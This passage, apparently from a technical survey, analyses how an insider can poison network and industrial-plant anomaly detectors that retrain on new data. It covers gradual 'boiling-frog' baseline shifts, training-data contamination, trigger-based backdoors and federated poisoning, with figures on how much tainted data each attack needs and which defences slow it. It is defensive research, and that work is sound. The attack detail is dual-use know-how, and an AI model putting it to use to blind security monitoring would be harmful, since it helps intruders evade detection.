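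Vassilev and colleagues expect false alarms to sharply lower the model's standard performance measures, which makes them easier to notice than one missed attack. False alarms can still help the insider. Kloft and Laskov note that an operator may respond by switching the system off, and that junk traffic can cause enough alarms for this without any change to the model. An overwhelmed team might also close alerts in bulk, which would put wrong labels into any pipeline that learns from closed alerts.

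### What the insider knows

Researchers usually sort attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's settings. In a black-box attack, they know almost nothing, though they may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Ozbek and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who knows the features and the general design of the pipeline.

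Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker has nearly complete knowledge. They argue that security should not depend on keeping the method secret, and that anyone who can watch the traffic reaching a server can collect roughly the data its detector learns from. This assumption seems generous for a network-wide model, because an ordinary office computer sees little of its neighbours' traffic, but it is realistic for a baseline built from one machine, because whoever has controlled that machine throughout the training period can know all the data.

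Severi and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who has a small sample of labelled traffic similar to the victim's and can query the classifier. Because queries cost money or risk discovery, they also tested methods that use only the attacker's own sample. Most employees could query a network detector only by sending traffic and waiting to see whether anyone reacts.

### What limits the insider

An insider who can only append data can't remove anyone else's traffic. In a network-wide model, legitimate records from the other 1,999 machines stay in the training data and dilute whatever the insider adds. Insiders can't delete records of their own earlier, ordinary behaviour either, but those records leave the training window as they age.

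The added traffic must also be valid, with packet lengths within the permitted limits and protocols on their usual ports. Because the features summarise whole groups of connections, the attacker can't set each feature separately. Severi and colleagues found ways to work within these limits, but say that poisoning this kind of data is often remarkably difficult.

Kravchik and colleagues assume that the attacker knows when the detector retrains. Without that knowledge, the attacker has to inject false data several times, and each attempt is another chance for someone to notice.

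The detector already in service may also catch the poisoning. In Kravchik and colleagues' setting, only data that raises no alert is used for retraining, so the attacker has to change the readings gradually. The attacker must also avoid making the detector flag normal readings, since a run of false alarms could lead operators to the sensor. Kloft and Laskov derived mathematical limits on how fast an attacker can move the baseline of their simple detector under such constraints.

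## How far can an insider shift a detector that keeps relearning what is normal?

If a detector would flag an attack today, an insider can disguise the attack or try to shift the detector's baseline until the attack counts as normal. Kloft and Laskov calculated how far the baseline can shift for one of the simplest anomaly detectors in use. The distance depends mainly on how long the detector keeps old data and how much of the new data the insider supplies.

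### A centre and a radius

The detector treats each record as a point whose coordinates are the record's features. It takes the average of its training points as the centre of normal behaviour and accepts a new point only if it lies within a fixed distance r of that centre. With two features, the accepted region is a circle. The detector adds each accepted point to its training data and updates the centre.

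The insider wants it to accept one particular attack that lies outside the circle. Append access is enough for this, because every point they get accepted pulls the average slightly towards itself. Kloft and Laskov measure progress by the relative displacement D:

D = (distance the centre has moved towards the attack) / r

At D = 1, the centre has moved by one radius. At D = 2, the detector accepts an attack that began three radii from the centre, because the attack is now one radius away.

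The detector rejects any point further than r from the centre, which limits how far a single point can move the centre. The most effective point lies exactly r away, in the direction of the attack. If the average covers m points including this one, the centre moves by r/m, which adds 1/m to D. The first two results below come from adding up these steps.

### Unlimited memory and a fixed window

Suppose the detector starts with n ordinary points and never forgets any. The first attack point adds 1/(n + 1) to D, the second adds 1/(n + 2), and each later one adds a little less. After i attack points:

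D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Solving for i shows that the insider needs at least n(e^D − 1) attack points, so the number needed grows exponentially with the distance. If n is 10,000, moving the centre by two radii takes at least about 63,900 points.

However, a detector that never forgets also becomes slower and slower to adapt to legitimate changes, which is the reason for retraining in the first place. Most systems therefore limit how much they remember. Kloft and Laskov analyse a detector whose window always holds n points. In the version that is easiest to solve, each new point replaces a copy of the current average. The number of points never grows, so every attack point adds the same 1/n:

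D = i/n

Two radii now take only 20,000 points. A larger window slows the insider in proportion but never stops them.

Other rules for choosing which stored point to remove don't help much. Removing a random point gives the same result on average, and Kloft and Laskov treat removing the oldest point as essentially equivalent. Removing the oldest can be somewhat worse for the defender, because the first points removed are ordinary ones that were holding the centre in place. They also tried replacing the stored point most similar to the new one, which might be expected to preserve variety. In simulations with 100 stored points, the centre still moved at a steady rate, and faster when the data had more features.

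### A limited share of the data

Both results assume that the insider supplies all the new data. On a shared system, ordinary records also keep arriving, and they pull the centre back towards its starting point more strongly the further it has moved.

Let ν be the attacker's share of the new data. Each attack point lies one radius beyond the current centre, at D + 1, while the ordinary points still average 0. The centre stops moving when it equals the average of everything coming in:

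D = ν(D + 1) + (1 − ν) × 0

This gives D = ν/(1 − ν). The expected displacement approaches this value but never exceeds it, however long the insider continues. If the insider's share ν is small, the centre covers about 95% of the distance in roughly three windows' worth of data. The insider needs a share of at least two thirds to move the centre by two radii.

The table compares the three cases for n = 10,000.

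| Displacement D | Attack points, unlimited memory | Attack points, fixed window | Share needed when others also supply data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,052 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 6,487 | 5,000 | 33% |
| 1 | 17,183 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 63,891 | 20,000 | 67% |
| 3 | 190,855 | 30,000 | 75% |

Giving the detector a longer memory offers almost no protection against an attack that already lies close to its boundary. Limiting the insider's share of the training data works better because it caps how far the detector can shift, while a longer memory only slows the shift.

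### What the proofs assume

The model assumes that the attacker knows almost everything about the detector and can produce any data point they need. Real insiders would usually be less capable, so in this respect the limits tend to overstate how far they could shift the detector.

The assumptions about ordinary traffic are less cautious. The analysis assumes that its average never drifts and that every ordinary point lies within r of the original centre. The calculation of ν/(1 − ν) also assumes that the detector keeps accepting all ordinary traffic after its centre has moved, but a displaced circle would begin to reject some of it. Rejected records don't enter the training data, so the attacker's share would rise and the centre would move further, causing more rejections.

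Kloft and Laskov's main theorem deals with this by limiting false alarms. If the detector flags more than a fraction α of ordinary points, the operator restores a safe earlier version and stops the updates. The expected displacement is then at most:

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For an attacker's share of 5% and a false-alarm limit of 0.5%, this comes to 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 from the simpler formula. A strict limit on false alarms therefore preserves nearly all the protection. But the operator has to measure the false-alarm rate before the new data reaches the model, so Kloft and Laskov suggest holding the data back for a period such as 24 hours. Somebody also has to decide which alarms are false, and an insider with a believable explanation could interfere with that decision.

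They tested the theory on 2,950 real web requests and 20 kinds of exploit. The exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, compared with two radii in the example above. An attacker who supplied all the new data could hide any of the exploits by replacing at most 35% of the stored points. When others supplied data too, the formula predicted that the attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the new data, depending on the exploit. They simulated the attack in full for the exploit with the 15.2% prediction, and it failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

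That is a close match, but it covers only one exploit and a small set of requests. It also suggests an insider may not need to move a baseline far, because attacks that resemble normal traffic start close to the boundary.

### One machine among 2,000

For the invented network of 2,000 machines, the formula D = ν/(1 − ν) shows how much an insider's influence depends on what the baseline covers.

| What the baseline covers | Attacker's share | Furthest expected displacement |
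|---|---|---|
| Whole network, one hostile machine | 0.05% | 0.0005 radii |
| Whole network, twenty hostile machines | 1% | 0.01 radii |
| One server used equally by ten machines, one hostile | 10% | 0.11 radii |
| One machine, half its records ordinary work | 50% | 1 radius |
| One machine, all its records chosen by the insider | 100% | No limit |

The fourth case might describe an intruder who shares a computer with its unsuspecting owner. The owner's normal work limits how far the intruder can shift the baseline, though neither of them knows it.

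In the last case, time is the main constraint. The machine's 28-day window holds 140,000 records. By the formula D = i/n, moving the centre two radii would take 280,000 records, or eight weeks. The invented network retrains weekly and drops its oldest records, which makes the attack a little faster. Over the first six retrainings, the total displacement would grow to 0.25, 0.56, 0.95, 1.44, 1.80 and 2.19 radii. An intruder would have moved the centre by about half a radius if discovered after the median 14 days, and by more than six radii after the 122 days typical of espionage cases.

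These figures come from a simple model, and nobody has measured them on a real network. Real features constrain one another, so an insider may not be able to produce the ideal points. Some detectors also recalculate their radius at each retraining, which could help the insider if the added traffic is widely spread. The difference between shared and individual baselines is probably more reliable than the number of weeks.

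A low displacement doesn't rule out every kind of poisoning. The formula applies to a detector defined only by an average and a radius. A more flexible model can also learn backdoors, and Spelter and colleagues planted backdoors using a tiny share of the data.

### Boiling-frog poisoning

Security researchers call slow poisoning a "boiling frog" attack, after the fable of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating up. Benjamin Rubinstein, Blaine Nelson and others studied this attack on a detector that monitors traffic volumes across a backbone, the long-distance links that connect a large network's sites.

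The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method for finding the main patterns in data with many variables. On a backbone, one pattern might be that traffic on most links rises during the working day. The detector treats the strongest patterns as normal and raises an alert when too much of the current traffic doesn't fit them.

PCA picks out whatever varies most, so an attacker can influence it by adding variation. In these experiments, the attacker planned a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic, and first sent extra traffic of fluctuating volume, called chaff, along the same route. The detector learned to treat large swings on that route as normal, so the later flood stood out less.

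*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008) reports that an attacker who controlled just one site in a network could make a flood six times as likely to escape detection by sending junk traffic, or chaff, while the detector was collecting training data. The measurements came from 54 links in Abilene, a research network with 12 sites, and were averaged over five-minute periods. After training on clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. That rate doubled when chaff increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 4%, and reached 24% with a 10% increase. Chaff worked better when the attacker adjusted it to the traffic already entering at their site than when they added it at random.

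The poisoned detector was seriously weakened but still caught about three quarters of the floods. The attacker controlled an entire network site. An attacker with a single office computer would usually struggle to raise the traffic on a busy backbone link by 10%, but might manage it on a quiet link to a branch office.

In the boiling-frog version, the attacker starts with very little chaff and adds more over several rounds of retraining. Each new model is trained on the previous round's chaff, so a slightly larger amount looks normal in the next round. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, from the same line of research, reports that this greatly reduces the amount of chaff needed while making the attack only moderately longer. That favours an intruder who can wait, because a small increase in traffic is less likely to attract attention.

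Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, tested three schemes for poisoning a detector based on principal component analysis (PCA) and developed a defence. Standard PCA is sensitive to extreme measurements because a few very large values can account for much of the variation in the data. Their defence, ANTIDOTE, replaces it with a robust method that limits how much extreme values influence the learned patterns. The robust detector performed nearly as well as the original on clean data and much better on poisoned data.

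Robust methods of this kind generally need most of the data to be uncorrupted. That is reasonable to expect on a backbone where the attacker controls one of twelve sites. The assumption fails when the baseline is built from a single hijacked machine, because most of the traffic is then the insider's and any ordinary records would look like the outliers. Methods for filtering training data when no clean sample exists have a similar difficulty.

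### Neural detectors in water and chemical plants

Kloft and Laskov's detector has only a centre and a radius, and even the PCA detector is fairly simple. Many newer detectors use neural networks, and experiments on industrial plants have led to opposite conclusions about how easily an attacker can shift such detectors.

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested a detector built on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal sensor readings reconstructs similar readings well and unusual ones badly, so the detector raises an alert when the reconstruction error passes a threshold. The attacker knew everything about the model and could falsify sensor readings, but had to do so gradually to avoid alerts.

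Kravchik and Shabtai tried to hide ten attacks that falsified a sensor's readings, taken from a dataset recorded at a small water-treatment plant built for research in Singapore. They could not hide any of them at full size. When they made the attacks smaller, four initially got past the detector. Three of those were caught once the detector also watched two related sensors. The fourth had been small enough to pass without any poisoning, and a stricter threshold caught it.

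Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that physical processes make poisoning difficult because the readings depend on one another. The water level in a tank, for example, depends on inflow and outflow. If a model learns to accept a false level, it may start to raise false alarms on genuine readings. The model was also small, so it had little capacity to learn an exception without changing how it treated other readings.

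In 2021, Kravchik and colleagues got very different results with the same dataset and the same type of network, hiding each of the seven attacks they tried in at least one setting. The number of sensors does not explain the difference, because both studies tested two of the attacks on the first water tank's level sensor with the same four signals and the same alert threshold. In 2020, poisoning failed to hide either attack, even after the researchers made the attacks much smaller. In 2021, it succeeded in most configurations, with between 1 and 35 poisoning samples, each a stretch of falsified readings.

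Several other things differed:

| | Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020 | Kravchik and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Ten, on several types of sensor | Seven, all on water-level sensors |
| Size of the false readings | As recorded, often far outside the normal range | At most the width of the normal range |
| Source of the attack data | Recordings of attacks, without the true readings | The same manipulations applied to normal recordings |
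| Retraining | New poison added to existing training data | Started from the original model, using new poison and recent normal data |
| Result | None hidden at full size | All hidden in at least one setting |

Attack size probably explains part of the difference. One recorded attack in the 2020 study was more than 22 times the sensor's normal range, which is hard to make a model accept as routine. But size can't explain why the studies got opposite results on two attacks that both tested with the same signals and threshold, so the source of the data or the retraining method must also have mattered. Recordings made during an attack also include the plant's reactions to it, which may have made the 2020 attacks harder to imitate. Because attack size, data source and retraining method all differed between the two studies, the results don't show how much each contributed.

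The detector still offered some resistance in the 2021 results. The harder attacks often required more poisoned data than the original training set contained, at least in tests on artificial signals. One of the seven attacks succeeded against a strict threshold only when the model processed two readings at a time, and failed when it processed ten or more. But Kravchik and colleagues also found that, given unlimited time, they could make the detector accept almost any attack that its output could represent. This resembles the D = i/n result, probably because a compromised sensor supplies all the data about its own reading, so there are no honest records of that reading to offset the false ones.

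### A plant that reacts

Both studies used recorded data, so nothing in the plant could respond to the false readings. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) added a simulated chemical plant that researchers commonly use to test control systems. Its controllers respond to every false reading, for example by closing a valve, which changes other sensors' readings. Unless an attacker predicts how the whole plant will react, the poisoning itself will raise an alert or shut the plant down too early.

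The team devised four attacks that force the plant into an emergency shutdown, and hid all four with between 4 and 11 poisoning samples. In three cases, poisoning reduced alerts from 276, 73 and 133 to zero. In the fourth, alerts fell from 349 to 71, and the remaining ones came just before the shutdown, too late to be useful.

This is the most realistic of the three studies, but its attacker also had the most help. The attacker knew the detector in full and trained separate models on many simulated runs to predict how the plant would react and choose a safe moment to act. An attacker at a real plant could seldom rehearse like that without causing the alarms they wanted to avoid. A government-backed group with a good simulation of the target might come closer to this level of preparation.

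The attacks were much less effective when the attacker had incomplete knowledge of the detector. Poison created for an autoencoder failed against another type of neural network in all 70 combinations tested. It lowered the second model's reconstruction error by a similar amount, but not enough to stop the alerts. When the detector was still an autoencoder but used a different training method, between 28% and 40% of the successful attacks still worked. Keeping the model secret therefore seems to give some protection, though a defender shouldn't rely on it against someone who can read the model store.

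The researchers also tried three defences:

- **A stricter alert threshold.** This made poisoning slower or impossible. On the water-plant data, they could lower the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 without adding false alarms.
- **Longer sequences of readings.** These usually increased the amount of poison needed. The detector's overall F1 score fell only slightly, from 0.846 for single readings to 0.824 for sequences of 40.
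- **Two detectors in parallel.** One looked at short sequences and the other at longer ones, and either could raise an alert. On artificial signals, an attack that needed 8 poisoning samples against the first and 5 against the second needed 62 against both.

The result for two detectors is promising but comes from a small test. Both detectors also learned from the same data, so someone who controls all of that data might still be able to shift both with enough time.

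### Does slow change mean drift?

*AI Data Security* (NSA, 2025), joint guidance from US, Australian, New Zealand and British security agencies, gives operators a simple way to tell drift from poisoning. According to the guidance, gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones are more likely to be attempts to compromise the model, because attackers often want a quick and significant effect.

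The advice is probably right about frequency, since almost every deployed model experiences drift and few face a determined attacker inside the network. Suppose that 300 of the 2,000 machines in the invented network slowly change their behaviour over three months for harmless reasons, while an insider slowly poisons the baseline of one other machine. Of the 301 gradual changes, 300 would be harmless, but a security team that dismissed them all for that reason would miss the only attack.

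The advice is weakest for the detectors in this section. Their training rules often exclude data that raises an alert, so sudden poisoning would mostly fail before it reached the model, and the poisoning that gets through is gradual. Boiling-frog attacks also keep each change close to the latest model's baseline, which makes them look like drift.

Abrupt changes can easily be innocent too. The NSA guidance lists causes of drift that include a data source switching from miles to kilometres and a merger that gives staff new patterns of access. Either could happen overnight. An operator who followed the rule strictly would investigate the merger and ignore the slow poisoning.

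The guidance also recommends continuously monitoring accuracy and performance. This helps against crude poisoning, but targeted poisoning like that in the industrial studies may barely affect either.

The source of a change may be more informative than its speed. If a firmware update changes a camera's traffic, other cameras of the same model should change similarly at about the same time. A change confined to one machine deserves more attention, especially if nobody can connect it to a new job or new software. This comparison fails if the insider controls the whole group or if the machine has no close peers.

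It also helps to compare each new model with an older one as well as with last week's. In the worked example of a single machine's baseline, the centre moved by at most half a radius at each weekly retraining, but after six weeks it was more than two radii from where it began. Every step could pass a weekly check, but a comparison with a six-week-old copy would show the full distance. The security team could also test each new model against a fixed collection of attacks and investigate if it misses one that the previous model detected.

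Legitimate drift also accumulates, as it did for many of the smart devices that Azizi and colleagues studied, so a large distance from the old copy is a reason to investigate rather than proof of an attack. The old copy must also date from before the insider arrived. No such copy could have existed at Littleton, where the intruders were on the network before the sensors were.

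## How little tainted data is enough to blind a detector?

In recent experiments, attack records equal to 1% of the training data ruined some anomaly detectors and left others almost unchanged. Backdoors, which hide only the traffic that carries a chosen pattern, needed as little as 0.001%. However, the 0.001% result came from editing the training records directly, which most insiders can't do.

### Attack traffic in a network baseline

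Gradual poisoning takes planning, but contamination can happen whenever an intruder attacks while the sensors are recording. In *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination* (2024), Nkashama, Félicien and colleagues extended their group's 2022 tests of six neural anomaly detectors to newer datasets. They mixed unaltered attack records into clean training data, up to 12% of the total, and averaged each result over 20 runs. An insider with only append access could cause this kind of contamination by sending attack traffic.

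The table gives F1 scores on two of the datasets. KDDCUP is the old simulated dataset described earlier. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 simulates a larger, more modern network, and its attacks include infiltration from the inside.

| Detector | KDDCUP, clean | KDDCUP, 12% | 2018 data, clean | 2018 data, 5% | 2018 data, 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder (DAE) | 0.938 | 0.699 | 0.602 | 0.422 | 0.234 |
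| Autoencoder that re-selects its training data (DUAD) | 0.968 | 0.913 | 0.573 | 0.527 | 0.433 |
| Density estimate (DAGMM) | 0.938 | 0.407 | 0.417 | 0.304 | 0.159 |
| Energy-based network (DSEBM) | 0.967 | 0.925 | 0.329 | 0.325 | 0.318 |
| Adversarial networks (ALAD) | 0.947 | 0.826 | 0.495 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| Self-supervised network (NeuTraLAD) | 0.937 | 0.817 | 0.617 | 0.491 | 0.248 |

After clean training, NeuTraLAD and the plain autoencoder were the best of the six detectors on the newer data, but each lost about 60% of its score at 12% contamination. DSEBM's score hardly changed, but it was already low. Even after clean training, DSEBM missed 63% of attacks, and about 70% of its alerts were false.

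DUAD held up best among the detectors that had worked reasonably well. It repeatedly sorts its training data into clusters and keeps the more uniform ones, which seems to remove some of the attacks. Nkashama and colleagues also modified DUAD and the plain autoencoder so that normal records cluster more tightly in their compressed form. At 12% contamination, this raised the plain autoencoder's score from 0.234 to 0.420, but DUAD's only from 0.433 to 0.437.

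The detectors held up much better on KDDCUP, where four of the six still scored above 0.8 at 12%. These results probably understate the risk from insiders, because attacks in KDDCUP look very different from normal traffic, whereas infiltration traffic in the 2018 data overlaps with it. Traffic from an intruder who uses ordinary administrative tools, as at Littleton, would presumably overlap with it too.

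For all these scores, the researchers also used labelled attacks, which few companies have, to choose the alert threshold that gave each detector its best F1 score. A security team without labelled attacks would have to guess the threshold, and would probably do worse.

In the hypothetical network of 2,000 machines, contaminating 5% of a network-wide training window would take the entire output of 100 machines, and contaminating 12% would take that of 240. One hostile machine could contaminate that large a share only if the baseline were built from much less traffic, such as that of a single server.

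### Contamination in a water plant

Ozbek and colleagues tested lower levels of contamination, from 1% to 10% of the clean data, on their eleven detectors for a water-treatment plant. They picked recorded attacks either at random or by closeness to the average normal reading, and added them to the normal data. The table shows each detector's score after clean training and its largest loss across all the tests.

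| Detector | How it judges a reading | Clean F1 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstructs 30 readings in sequence | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Density around 20 neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector | Angles to 10 neighbours | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstructs one reading | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest reading | 0.848 | 0.648 |
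| One-class SVM | A learned boundary around the data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | The main patterns in the data | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histograms | How common each value is | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Clusters | Distance from large clusters | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits isolate it | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| Robust covariance | Distance from a trimmed average | 0.726 | 0.126 |

Adding 1% of randomly chosen attacks cut the LSTM autoencoder's score from 0.881 to 0.440. The nearest-neighbour detector's score fell to 0.335, the local outlier factor's to 0.398 and the angle-based detector's to 0.305. A team that compared detectors only on clean data would probably have picked one of the most fragile.

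Five similar attack readings in the training data are enough to make the nearest-neighbour detector treat a repeat as normal. PCA and histograms summarise the whole dataset, so a few odd readings have little effect on them. The isolation forest did no worse with tainted data, but it missed 42% of attacks even after clean training. On this evidence, PCA and the SVM seem a better compromise.

The test may exaggerate how much accidental contamination harms the neighbour-based detectors. The researchers split most of the data into training and test sets at random, one reading at a time. An attack reading in the training data could therefore come from just before or after one in the test data, making the two nearly identical. Such close matches are fairly realistic, however, for an insider who rehearses one attack and then repeats it.

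When little of the data was tainted, attack readings that resembled the average normal reading usually did less damage than randomly selected ones. The random selection covered a wide range of attacks, so it led the detector to accept more of the attacks in the test. Camouflage could still work for an insider who needs the detector to accept only one attack.

Ozbek and colleagues assume that attack readings enter a stored archive of normal data, either because someone inserts them or because staff fail to mark an attack period. The insider who best fits this assumption can write to the archive or influence its labels. Someone who controls only a sensor would have to carry out the attack and hope that nobody removes that period from the training data.

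### A backdoor that needs no false labels

A classifier, unlike an anomaly detector, learns to treat attack traffic as harmless only if someone labels it that way. Severi and colleagues avoided the need for false labels by adding a trigger, a pattern of extra connections, to harmless traffic. The victim labels that traffic correctly, and the classifier learns to associate the pattern with harmless traffic. The attacker can later add the same pattern to malicious traffic to disguise it.

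Most of the tests used CTU-13, a recording of about 9 million connections on a university network. The recording includes traffic from a botnet, a group of hijacked machines under common control. The tests measured the attack success rate, the fraction of test inputs carrying the trigger that the poisoned model misclassifies as the attacker wants. Each measurement used 200 malicious data points that a clean model had classified correctly.

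The attack success rate against gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees, reached 0.7 when 0.1% of the training data carried the pattern and 0.95 when 1% did. The classifiers' F1 score on ordinary traffic fell by less than 0.037 on average. Earlier studies had generally poisoned at least 2% of the data. Results varied between runs, partly because longer patterns tended to work better. Longer patterns are also easier to notice.

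The choice of model and features made a large difference. A neural network was generally harder to fool than gradient boosting. When the team gave it features learned by an autoencoder instead of traffic statistics, the attack became much weaker:

| Share of training data poisoned | Attack success rate with learned features |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.013 |
| 1% | 0.066 |
| 2% | 0.166 |
| 5% | 0.406 |
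| 10% | 0.634 |

In these tests, the trigger made up half the connections in each poisoned block, yet 1% poisoning had almost no effect. This suggests that learned features hinder poisoning, although the attacker had not designed the trigger with them in mind.

The percentages in the main tests are shares of data points, the 30-second groups described earlier, rather than of raw connections, so a poisoned point may include ordinary connections as well as the attacker's. If all 2,000 machines in the invented network behave alike, each supplies 0.05% of the points. To reach 0.1%, an insider would have to put the pattern into every point from two machines for all 28 days. An intruder with several machines might manage that, but an employee with one computer would have to generate far more traffic than usual.

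One of the tests closely matches the case of an ordinary employee who wants to use a banned application without being caught by the company's network monitoring. Severi and colleagues used a public dataset from 2016 to train classifiers to distinguish video from either file transfers or chat. The attacker added the pattern to permitted traffic and then used it to disguise video. An employee could do this with their own computer, without stealing an account or tampering with any logs.

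The attack again worked well with little poisoned data, and F1 scores on clean data fell by no more than 0.046. But the evidence is weaker than for the botnet. The file-transfer classifiers were already mediocre, with F1 scores of 0.72 and 0.80. The chat dataset was so small that 0.1% of its training data was a single point, so the team had to test somewhat higher percentages.

### The 0.001% result

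Spelter and colleagues tainted a share of the data one hundredth the size of the lowest share in the botnet tests. They trained a neural network on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 to recognise several kinds of attack, then planted backdoors that made it classify attacks as harmless. The network's accuracy on unaltered traffic stayed at about 97%.

The headline figure of 0.001% is the most favourable case for the attacker. The table below shows the results of one series of tests on brute-force attacks, which are attempts to guess passwords. The full dataset has about 16.2 million records, and the counts in the second column assume that the team used nearly all of them, with 80% going into training.

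| Share poisoned | Approximate records in the experiment | Attack success rate | Same share of the invented network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 130 | 0.28 | 2,800 records |
| 0.002% | 260 | 0.79 | 5,600 records |
| 0.005% | 650 | 1.00 | 14,000 records |

Some other triggers worked nearly every time even at the lowest levels. Triggers based on packet timing were generally more effective than those based on packet rates, and changing two features at once could be more effective still.

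Spelter and colleagues also found that a large enough change to one feature can fool a model trained on clean data, so some of the reported success may be ordinary evasion. But the rise from 28% to 100% as the poison increased fivefold suggests that most of the effect in that series came from the training data.

One machine in the invented network sends 2,800 records in about half a day and 14,000 in less than three days, but these may not be the kind of records the attack needs. The experimenters changed numbers in a prepared dataset, after software had converted the traffic into features. They assume an attacker with "limited control over the training data" and don't say whether they also changed the poisoned records' labels.

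If the altered records were harmless ones with correct labels, an employee might be able to produce similar records by sending unusual traffic, but would not fully control packet timing, which depends partly on the network and the machine at the other end. If they were attack records marked as harmless, the attacker would also need to influence the labels. The result therefore applies best to someone with write access, such as a data engineer or an intruder who has reached the log store, and does not show that anyone with an office computer can plant a backdoor in half a day.

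*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* states more explicitly that the attacker has to both add the trigger and change the label. One route it suggests is to upload a poisoned dataset to a public hosting site and wait for the victim to train on it, which requires no access to the victim's network.

### One compromised device

*PCAP-Backdoor* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025) examines what an attacker could do with traffic from a single device. The attacker can supply only harmless traffic, cannot choose its labels, and knows nothing about the model except which features it uses. The tests covered an industrial control system and nine smart devices.

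When poisoned recordings made up 2% of the training data, the attack success rate was between 0.72 and 0.98 in eleven of twelve tests. In the other test, which used data from Mirai, malware that hijacks smart devices, the rate was 0.39. Chathoth and Lee suggest that the Mirai dataset was too small and divided among too many devices, so each device contributed little. This fits the general pattern that an insider has less influence when more machines share a model.

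The paper compares the backdoor with relabelling attacks as harmless, which required changing between 15% and 80% of the labels. This comparison makes the backdoor look more efficient than it is. Relabelling had to make the model miss every attack of that kind, while the backdoor hides only attacks that carry the trigger. The model still caught between 2% and 61% of those, depending on the test.

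An insider who controlled one device would have the append access that the paper assumes. But in the experiments, the researchers inserted packets into stored recordings, including replies that appeared to come from other machines. On a live network, an attacker can't count on other machines to send the required replies at the right moment. The study shows that correctly labelled traffic can create a backdoor, but not that a hijacked camera could generate that traffic in practice.

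The number of machines needed to supply 2% of the data also depends on the network. If nine devices are equally active, each supplies about 11% of the data, so one can easily provide the poisoned data. In the invented network, 2% is the entire output of 40 machines.

### When sites share models instead of traffic

Organisations that don't want to pool their traffic can use federated learning. Each site trains a model on its own data and sends only the model to a central server, which combines the models and returns the result. The server never receives the traffic, so it can't inspect the training data for attacks.

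Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, attacked a system of this kind using only compromised smart devices. In each home, a gateway monitored the devices and trained a local anomaly detector. The attacker could make the devices send malicious traffic for the gateways to learn from, but did not control the gateways themselves.

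With 100 gateways, the combined model accepted all the malicious test traffic as normal when 20 gateways each had a compromised device that sent malicious traffic equal to 35% of its gateway's harmless traffic. If the gateways had equal amounts of clean data, malicious packets made up about 6.5% of the total. The attacker could not get all the malicious test traffic accepted with devices on only 5% of the gateways.

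This is a much larger share than in the other backdoor studies, probably because the attacker had the harder task of making the detector accept real malware traffic without a separate trigger. The result is close to deliberate contamination, though Nguyen and colleagues call it a backdoor.

The study is also one of the few to test whether the detector already in service would catch the poisoning. The team gradually increased the malicious traffic from five types of device until the detector raised an alert. On average, this happened when malicious traffic reached about 37% of the volume of harmless traffic, so an attacker could send a lot of it undetected while the device was busy.

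For a company with 100 branch offices, this attack would require a foothold in about 20. That is a lot of separate break-ins, but if every branch uses the same vulnerable camera model, the attacker might be able to use one flaw for all of them.

Other federated experiments suggest that clean sites can offset much of the poisoning. In *BRFID*, Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) trained an intrusion detector across three sites, one of which reversed up to 60% of its labels. That site's own accuracy fell from 99.96% to 84.33%, while the combined model remained stable. The server pooled decision trees from all three sites, so the trees from the two clean sites could presumably outvote the poisoned ones. The attacker needed control of the labels at one site and aimed to cause general errors rather than hide a particular attack.

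A review, *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), cites similar evidence that combining models can dilute the effect of false labels. But this depends on who holds the relevant data. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), an experiment on images, attackers relabelled pictures of circles as donuts. In one test, they controlled half the participants and 50.1% of all the training data but had almost no effect. In another, only three participants were hostile, but they held 64.3% of the circle pictures, and the poisoned model mistook 12.6% of circles for donuts.

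Something similar may apply to networks. A branch office might supply 1% of a company's traffic but nearly all of the traffic to one payroll server. An insider there could have a large influence over what the model learns about payroll, despite the office's small share of total traffic.

### The studies on one scale

The percentages in these studies measure different things and are based on different assumptions about the attacker's access. The table shows what each percentage would amount to in the invented network, assuming that all its machines are equally active.

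| Study | Tainted share | What the share counts | Access in the experiment | Equivalent in the invented network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nkashama and colleagues | 5% | Traffic records | Append would be enough | All traffic from 100 machines |
| Ozbek and colleagues | 1% | Sensor readings | Write access to an archive, or a labelling failure | No direct equivalent |
| Severi and colleagues | 0.1% | 30-second groups of connections | Append | Every group from two machines |
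| Spelter and colleagues | 0.001% | Traffic records | Changed records; labels unstated | 2,800 records |
| Chathoth and Lee | 2% | Data from poisoned recordings | Append assumed, but stored recordings edited | All traffic from 40 machines |
| Nguyen and colleagues | About 6.5% | Packets | Append at a fifth of the sites | All traffic from 130 machines |

In every study where an attacker could clearly taint the data just by sending traffic, one ordinary machine would supply too small a share to blind a model that covers the whole network. One machine could supply enough only in the experiment where researchers changed the records themselves. When a baseline covers just one server or one machine, however, a single insider can exceed most of these shares without sending more traffic than usual.

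### Share or number?

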